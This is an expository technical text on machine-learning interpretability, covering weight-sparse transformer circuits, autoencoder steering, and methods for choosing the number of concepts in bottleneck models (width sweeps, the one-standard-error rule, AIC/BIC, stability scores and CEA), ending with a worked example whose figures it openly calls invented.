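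A high interpretability score doesn't guarantee that a factor is useful for changing the model's behaviour. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders with about 50 to 820 active factors. They scored how well each autoencoder's factors could steer a language model's text towards a concept while keeping it fluent and on task. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so in a random pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest at 50 active factors (0.54) and absent at 820.

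### Counting the connections in a circuit

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations but leave its weights dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

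They measured interpretability by the size of the circuit a model needs for a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they removed as many neurons and channels as possible while keeping the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed each removed part at its average value instead of setting it to zero. The circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights that connect the remaining parts.

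Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text prediction. When they set more weights to zero in a model of fixed total size, its circuits shrank but its loss rose. When they made the model larger and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both circuit size and loss fell. A larger model has more possible connections to choose from and fewer non-zero weights per neuron, so having many parts available but using few of them helps here too.

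Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. Restricting only the attention connections reduces performance much less. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) kept only about 0.4% of the attention connections in already trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, without raising the loss.

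### What a small circuit shows about understanding

A researcher has fewer parts to study in a small circuit, but still has to work out what they do. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because the circuits looked simple.

One of these circuits uses 12 parts and nine connections to close a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early layer produces one signal for any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

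Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a high average indicates a nested list. From this mechanism, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out a bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake on new inputs is better evidence that people understand the circuit than the circuit's size is.

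A small circuit may solve a task differently from the complete model, because fixing the removed parts at their averages creates conditions that never occur in normal use. Gao and colleagues found that deleting a circuit from an otherwise intact model severely harmed the model's performance on the task. This shows that the model needs those parts, but not that they do the same thing in the complete model as in the isolated circuit. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's computation.

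Circuit size also doesn't show what the same weights do in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on varied text. A language model wrote a short rule for when a weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". The researchers then switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. The rule passed if this restored at least 75% of the lost performance, and if keeping the weight on only where the rule did not apply restored at most 25%.

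In a sparse model, 9.6% of the non-zero weights had a short description that was reliable on new text, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture and 15% in a model from Gao and colleagues. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to describe, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights tested in each model still had no reliable short description. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also acknowledges that large parts of its models' computation remain uninterpreted.

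## How to vary the number of latent variables and choose it

Published models of the same task can use very different numbers of concepts. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that one model of the 200 bird species has 10,000 concepts and another has 32. A designer can compare sizes with a width sweep, which trains the same model at several values of *K*. Accuracy often levels off as *K* grows, so a wide range of values looks equally good. The choice among them depends on whether the factors keep their meaning and how many factors people have to read.

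### Running a width sweep

The experimenter should retrain the model for each number of factors *K*. Deleting factors from a trained wide model makes narrow bottlenecks look worse than they are, because the remaining factors were trained to work with the deleted ones.

Training a separate model for every width is expensive. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead train one encoder with several predictors, which use nested lists such as the first 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They order the concepts before training. At each step, they add the concept *c<sub>i</sub>* with the highest value of

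$$I(c_i;y)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c_j\in S} I(c_i;c_j)$$

where *y* is the correct answer and *S* is the set of concepts already chosen. The first term rewards information about the answer, and the second penalises overlap with earlier concepts. Chen and colleagues report that the nested model performs about as well as separately trained ones. But the ordering can miss concepts that matter only in combination. In the exclusive-or example, neither concept carries any information about the output on its own, so the rule has no reason to choose either one early. All points on a nested curve also share one encoder, so an unlucky training run affects every width.

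The curve also depends on which concepts the designer includes at each width. *AnyBottle* starts with an unrestricted classifier, the teacher, and a large pool of features from a sparse autoencoder. It repeatedly adds the feature that best explains the remaining difference between the bottleneck's output and the teacher's. On average across six image datasets, this process selected 145 concepts and trailed the teacher by 0.4 points. Choosing features at random led to 231 concepts and a gap of 2.1 points. The number of concepts a task appears to need therefore depends partly on the selection method.

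Everything else about the model should stay the same across the sweep, including the encoder, the type of predictor and any limit on the number of concepts per class. Fixing the training settings can make the comparison unfair, because a learning rate that works well with eight factors may work badly with four. The experimenter should instead put the same effort into tuning for each number of factors.

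Repeated runs show how much of the curve is noise. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained each of their models 20 times. On the birds, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 12.3 percentage points for one competing method and 1.6 for their own. With three runs, the competing method's average would have a standard error of about 7 points, enough to hide most differences between widths.

Repeating training with different random seeds measures how much the results vary on the same data, but not how much they depend on which data the experimenter collected. Cross-validation, which uses each part of the data once as the test set, measures some of that dependence. If *s* is the standard deviation of the results from *F* parts, or folds, their average has a standard error of roughly *s*/√*F*. This formula is approximate because the training sets overlap. *MT-HCCAR* (2024) uses it to choose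 among neural networks that estimate cloud properties. An experimenter who runs several seeds per fold should average their results within each fold before computing *s*, since extra seeds don't add data. The experimenter should not use the final test set to choose *K*.

The sweep also needs an unrestricted model trained on the same folds. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that judges pain from photographs of sheep's faces. It measures agreement with the correct labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The bottleneck, which makes a three-way decision from eight numbers, scored 0.524, and an unrestricted encoder scored 0.609.

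A random-concept baseline shows how much accuracy depends on which concepts are named, since a long enough list of random words can give the same accuracy as a meaningful list. If the accuracy curves for real and random concepts meet at some *K*, high accuracy there is not evidence that the named concepts matter. For a model with a side channel, the sweep should also include *K* = 0 to measure the side channel's accuracy alone.

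The experimenter should plot a measure of interpretability beside accuracy, and this measure needs a baseline too. In the sheep study, the model described 80.1% of facial regions correctly, but always guessing the most common state of each region would have been right 86.9% of the time. The model was still useful because it gave up some accuracy on common states to detect rare signs of pain. The paper recommends reporting how often the model detects each state instead of pooling all the states.

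### What a flat or falling curve shows

*Noise estimation of SDE from a single data trajectory* (2025) fits equations with different numbers of terms and describes three regimes. Error is high with very few terms, stays low over a middle range, and rises again when the equation overfits. Sweeps of neural bottleneck size often show only part of this pattern.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tried 4, 8, 12, 16 and 18 nodes in *CHOQOLATE* on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and chose eight. The model sorts the photographs into six types of place using 80 kinds of object as concepts, which it merges into the nodes. With four nodes, accuracy dropped sharply for their model and all its competitors. Their model reached its highest accuracy with eight. Extra nodes did not improve it, and their word clouds increasingly repeated one another.

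This curve supports eight nodes over four or eighteen for this model and task. It doesn't show that eight is the minimum, because the researchers didn't test five, six or seven. It also doesn't show that six types of place need more than four variables, since four binary nodes can distinguish 16 cases and these nodes take continuous values. The drop more likely comes from what such nodes can express or from training, especially as the researchers kept the eight-node model's settings at every width.

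The number of nodes chosen for a small task doesn't carry over to larger ones either. With eight nodes, the model identified 88.5% of birds from 20 species but only 54.6% from all 200. The main comparison in the same paper gives a lower figure for the 200 species, 34.2%.

Accuracy can also rise gradually, with no clear threshold. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a model with 50 concepts was reasonably accurate, and accuracy kept improving until it nearly levelled off at around 300. A curve like this shows how much accuracy each additional group of concepts adds, but the designer still has to decide how much added accuracy justifies a longer list.

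The meaning of a model's latent factors can change with their number even when accuracy stays the same. In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) built ConRAT, which classifies a beer review as positive or negative from short excerpts. Each of its *K* concepts selects one excerpt of fixed length, and training discourages the excerpts from overlapping. The only labels used in training are the overall ratings. The researchers compared the excerpts with sentences that people had marked as describing appearance, aroma, palate, taste or overall impression, and measured the match by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

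| Concepts during training | Accuracy, 20-word excerpts | Match to human aspects | Accuracy, 10-word excerpts | Match to human aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 41.4 | 89.6% | 26.9 |
| 10 | 91.4% | 44.9 | 91.3% | 28.0 |
| 20 | 90.2% | 32.8 | 91.1% | 20.7 |

With 5,000 test reviews, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one width over another. But the match to human aspects drops by about a quarter between 10 and 20 concepts.

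The sweep is weaker evidence that 20 concepts are too many for a reader, because no reader sees 20. After training, Antognini and Faltings kept only the five concepts that overlapped least, whatever the original number. Twenty excerpts of 20 words total 400 words, but the average review has 184, so the excerpts must overlap. The five that overlap least may then be unusual passages rather than the aspects people recognise. The decline could come from this pruning as much as from the number of concepts.

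Accuracy may also stay flat because the model can predict the answer without using the latent factors. In *DISCERN*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) predict medical outcomes with a model that also estimates each patient's unobserved disease state. They varied the assumed number of latent factors from two to five, with three random seeds for each number. In two sets of simulated data, the true number was three. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

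The model recovered the disease state best with three factors, but its AUROC was only about 0.54 in the simpler simulation and 0.64 in the other. With any other number of factors, it did no better than chance. Its predictions of the outcome depended much less on the number of factors, and were about 3 to 5 points better than an ordinary network's at every number. In the simpler simulation, this gain was largest with two factors, where the estimates of the disease state were worse than chance. On real intensive-care records, the gain was between 4.5 and 5 points for every number of factors, and it varied as much between random seeds as between numbers of factors.

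The network that predicts the outcome also receives continuous patient features directly, so it doesn't depend on a correct disease state. Because the accuracy curve is flat, a wrong guess about the number of factors does little harm to predictions. The simulations show that recovery can peak at the correct number, but nobody knows that number for the intensive-care patients, and someone who wants to interpret the factors can't find it from the accuracy curve.

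### Rules based on prediction error

The simplest rule is to choose the width with the lowest cross-validated error. When the curve is nearly flat, this choice depends largely on chance. The one-standard-error rule instead takes the smallest width that is about as good as the best:

$$\hat K=\min\{K:\ \bar E(K)\le \bar E(K^*)+\mathrm{SE}(K^*)\}$$

Here *Ē*(*K*) is the average error across folds, *K*\* is the width with the lowest average error, and SE(*K*\*) is the standard error at that width. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), Breiman and colleagues applied the rule to regression trees in 1984 and found that it made the chosen trees more stable.

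The margin of one standard error is a convention that statistical theory doesn't single out as correct. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) compares it to the 5% significance level, another convention, which would correspond to a margin of about 1.6 standard errors. The rule also favors smaller models when an experiment is imprecise, because fewer or noisier folds widen the margin.

The original rule can choose too few factors because it treats the results at different widths as independent. If one fold contains unusually hard photographs, the error on that fold is high at every width. This increases the standard error but gives little information about which width is better. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) found this problem when choosing the number of resonances in nuclear data. The original rule selected far too few, while a version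 that allowed for the correlation came close to the true number. An experimenter can allow for the correlation by subtracting one width's error from another's on each fold and computing the standard error of those differences.

Cross-validated likelihood replaces classification error with the probability the model gives to the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{CVL}(K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_K^{(-i)}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

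The superscript means that the model did not train on the fold containing example *i*. The result is minus the held-out log loss, so higher values are better. Ji-An and colleagues used this measure for their tiny recurrent networks. When a model loses information, the measure can worsen before accuracy falls, but it is sensitive to a few confident mistakes. One example where the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.0001 adds about as much log loss as 87 examples where it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. With plenty of data, the measure may also keep improving by amounts too small to justify another factor, as it did with the extra states in Ashwood and colleagues' mouse model.

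### Why AIC and BIC fail for neural networks

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, avoid retraining on separate folds by adding a penalty for the number of fitted parameters:

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2p-2\ln\hat L,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=p\ln n-2\ln\hat L$$

where *p* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of training examples and *L̂* the highest likelihood the model can reach on them. The designer chooses the width with the lowest value.

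For a neural network, these penalties can be far too large. Suppose a frozen image network returns 2,048 features, and a concept bottleneck on top of it learns to identify 200 equally common bird species from 6,000 photographs. Each new concept adds 2,049 parameters to the encoder and 200 to the predictor, or 2,249 in total. To lower the AIC, it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 2,249, or 0.37 per photograph, and to lower the BIC, by more than 1.63 per photograph. Guessing among the 200 species gives a log-likelihood of −ln 200, or −5.3, per photograph, and perfect predictions would raise that only to zero, so they could never justify more than 14 concepts under AIC or three under BIC. Both limits are far too low, since Shi and colleagues' bird model was much more accurate with 300 concepts than with 50.

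The formulas count every parameter as if the data had to determine it separately. Penalties on large weights and early stopping limit how freely a network can use its parameters, and they also keep training from reaching the maximum likelihood. The theory behind both criteria also assumes that different parameter values produce different predictions. In a network, swapping two hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does changing the incoming weights of a unit with no outgoing weight. A hidden Markov model has a similar problem when it includes a state it never enters, although the criteria's penalties are less extreme because it has fewer parameters.

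### Completeness and stability

A completeness score measures how much of the unrestricted model's accuracy the bottleneck keeps. If *A<sub>K</sub>* is the accuracy with *K* factors, *A*<sub>full</sub> the accuracy of the unrestricted model and *A*<sub>0</sub> the accuracy of guessing, one simple version is

$$\frac{A_K-A_0}{A_{\text{full}}-A_0}$$

If guessing is 5% accurate, the bottleneck model 80% and the unrestricted model 82.5%, the score is (80 − 5)/(82.5 − 5), or about 97%. The designer then chooses the smallest *K* whose score passes a threshold such as 95%. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing prevents a model that has learned nothing from scoring high on a very unbalanced task. Leakage still raises the score, so a long list of random words can score high.

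*AnyBottle* monitors a related quantity, the share of the variation in the teacher's outputs that a linear combination of the selected concepts can explain:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{var}(R)}{\mathrm{var}(Y_T)}$$

Here *Y<sub>T</sub>* is the teacher's output and *R* is the part of it that the concepts don't explain. Selection stops when no useful candidate remains, when accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, when neither accuracy nor EV has improved for several rounds, or after a fixed number of rounds. The method then returns the set with the best validation accuracy. A high EV means that the concepts reproduce the teacher's behaviour, including any reliance on misleading clues.

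The paper also reports the smallest number of concepts that reaches 90%, 95% or 98% of the bottleneck's own final accuracy. On three of the six image datasets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough for 90%. The skin lesion dataset needed 135 for 90%, and more than twice as many for 98%. These figures measure how quickly returns diminish, but not whether the final bottleneck is good. A model that ends at 60% accuracy reaches 90% of its final accuracy at 54%, even if an unrestricted network would reach 85%.

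Stability across seeds is a test of the factors themselves. The experimenter trains the model twice, pairs each factor in one run with the most similar factor in the other, and averages their correlations:

$$S(K)=\frac{1}{K}\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\mathrm{corr}(c_k,\,c'_{\pi(k)})\big|$$

The pairing π uses each factor once, and the absolute value allows for factors that differ only in sign. With more than two runs, the score is the average over all pairs of runs. If *S*(*K*) falls sharply beyond some width, the additional factors probably reflect the random initialization more than the data, and a name given to one of them in one run may not apply in another.

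A factor can be highly stable without being meaningful, because a model can learn the same misleading background clue or merge the same two attributes into one factor in every run. The stability score is also of little use when labels fix the concepts in advance, since every run learns to match the same labels.

The selected number can vary for the same task. When *AnyBottle* sorted news articles by topic, it selected an average of 94 concepts with one teacher, with a standard deviation of 6 over three seeds. With a less accurate teacher, built on a different language model, it selected 30. Each number applies to a particular combination of task, network and teacher.

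### Combining accuracy and concept count

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose one score for accuracy and size, called concept-efficient accuracy (CEA). With *l* classes, the minimum number of binary concepts is *k* = ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *l*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with *m* concepts,

$$\mathrm{CEA}=\frac{\mathrm{accuracy}}{(\log_k m)^{\beta}}$$

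For 200 bird species, *k* is 8. A model with eight concepts has no penalty. For a model with 200, the penalty divides accuracy by 1.26 at the researchers' setting of β = 0.25. Going from 200 concepts to 400 then improves the penalized accuracy only if raw accuracy rises by about 3% of its value, for example from 70% to 72.2%.

Zhao and colleagues use the score to evaluate a model that shares some concepts among related classes, such as "hooves" for deer and horses, and reserves others for a single class, such as "a beak" for birds. They varied the maximum number of reserved concepts per class from zero to eight. Accuracy rose sharply when the maximum increased from zero to one and levelled off beyond two, while CEA was highest at one. However, their final models with the smaller of two image networks allowed up to five reserved concepts per class on six of the eleven datasets.

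The score makes the tradeoff between accuracy and size explicit, but β, which sets the weight given to size, has no natural value. In the researchers' results for the birds, one competing model is 66.6% accurate with 8,192 concepts, and another is 59.1% accurate with about 190, a number inferred from its CEA. The smaller model scores higher at β = 0.25 (46.9 to 46.2), but the larger one would score higher at β = 0.2 (49.7 to 49.1).

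CEA also counts every concept in the model, although a reader may see only five for each decision, and it doesn't test whether the concepts are named correctly. It therefore works best for choosing among models whose concepts have already passed a separate check of their meaning.

### Letting a model adjust its own list

Jiang and colleagues replace the sweep with a language-model agent that edits the list of concepts. GPT-4o proposes concepts from the class names, and a concept model trains on a small sample of photographs. The agent then treats a concept as supporting a class if the concept's average normalised score for that class exceeds 0.1.

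The method deletes any concept that supports no class. If two concepts support the same classes with nearly the same scores, it keeps the one that contributes more. It requests new concepts when a class has none, or when two classes have the same set of concepts. It stops when every class has its own combination. On CIFAR-10, this took four rounds and left nine concepts for ten classes.

The table compares the initial list with the adjusted one. Another language model scores interpretability by judging whether the concepts are true of a class and sufficient to identify it.

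| Dataset | Accuracy, initial list | Accuracy, adjusted list | Interpretability, initial list | Interpretability, adjusted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 74.6% | 67.9 | 79.3 |
| Flowers | 87.5% | 89.5% | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| Food | 85.3% | 85.2% | 70.9 | 80.0 |

The adjustments clearly improved the lists by these measures. But the stopping rule depends only on whether the average patterns of the classes differ, so it can stop while many individual photographs remain ambiguous. A designer would still need held-out results at several list sizes to know whether the final number of classes is a good choice.

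This bottleneck is also larger than its number of concepts suggests, because the model scores each concept separately for every class. To score "striped chest" for a photograph, it compares the photograph with texts that each combine the concept with a different class name. With 200 concepts and 200 species, it computes 40,000 scores. Some of the accuracy may come from the class names, because CLIP can often recognise a class from its name alone.

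GPT-4o also marks the concepts that are unrelated to each class, and the model can't use those as evidence for the class. Removing this restriction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.6% to 77.0% but lowered the interpretability score from 79.3 to 39.6. A short list of concepts therefore doesn't by itself ensure that the concepts are relevant to the classes they support.

### A selection worked from start to finish

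Suppose a designer wants to classify 20 kinds of bird with factors learned without labels and named afterwards. The figures in this example are invented. The designer sets aside a test set, divides the remaining photographs into five folds, and trains models with three seeds per fold at each of seven widths. Stability is *S*(*K*), and precision is the share of active factors whose names fit the photograph. CEA uses β = 0.25.

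| *K* | Accuracy | Standard error | Accuracy, random concepts | Stability | Concept precision | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.0% | 1.1 | 24% | 0.93 | 0.58 | 64.3 |
| 8 | 74.2% | 0.9 | 29% | 0.91 | 0.71 | 69.6 |
| 12 | 78.9% | 0.8 | 38% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 70.8 |
| 16 | 80.1% | 0.8 | 45% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 69.9 |
| 24 | 80.6% | 0.7 | 57% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 68.0 |
| 32 | 80.9% | 0.7 | 66% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 66.8 |
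| 48 | 80.7% | 0.8 | 74% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 64.8 |
| Unrestricted | 82.5% | 0.7 | – | – | – | – |

Accuracy is highest, at 80.9%, when *K* = 32. The one-standard-error rule selects the smallest *K* with accuracy above 80.9 − 0.7 = 80.2%, which is 24. Sixteen factors miss this cutoff by only 0.1 points, so the choice looks arbitrary, and the designer therefore compares the widths fold by fold. The model with 32 factors beats the one with 16 by an average of 0.8 points (standard error 0.3) and the one with 24 by 0.3 points (standard error 0.4). The advantage over 16 factors is probably real, but the advantage over 24 could easily be chance, so the paired comparison also favours 24.

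CEA instead selects 12 factors, because its penalty for using another 12 outweighs the 1.7 points of accuracy that another 12 would add. With β = 0.1, it would select 16.

The other columns help settle the disagreement. Precision is low at six factors, where each one must cover several attributes, and again at 32 and 48, where many names no longer fit. Accuracy with random concepts is 35 points lower than with learned ones at 16 factors but only about 7 points lower at 48, so accuracy at the largest width depends little on what the factors mean. Stability drops from 0.84 at 16 factors to 0.71 at 24. This would happen if 16 factors matched between runs as well as before and the eight new ones had a correlation of only 0.45. The designer can check this by looking at each factor separately.

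Before the sweep, the designer decided that the model's accuracy must be within 3 points of the unrestricted network's, with a stability of at least 0.80 and a precision of at least 0.75. With 12 factors, the model is 3.6 points less accurate than the unrestricted network, and with 24 it is too unstable and imprecise. Only the 16-factor model meets all three requirements, although neither CEA at its usual setting nor the one-standard-error rule selected it. Someone who needed only predictions could ignore stability and precision, and use 24 factors or the unrestricted network.

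The designer then trains the 16-factor model on all five folds and evaluates it once on the test set. If it scores 79.3% there, the designer reports that accuracy rather than the 80.1% from the sweep, because choosing among several widths on the same folds tends to favour one that scored well on them partly by chance.
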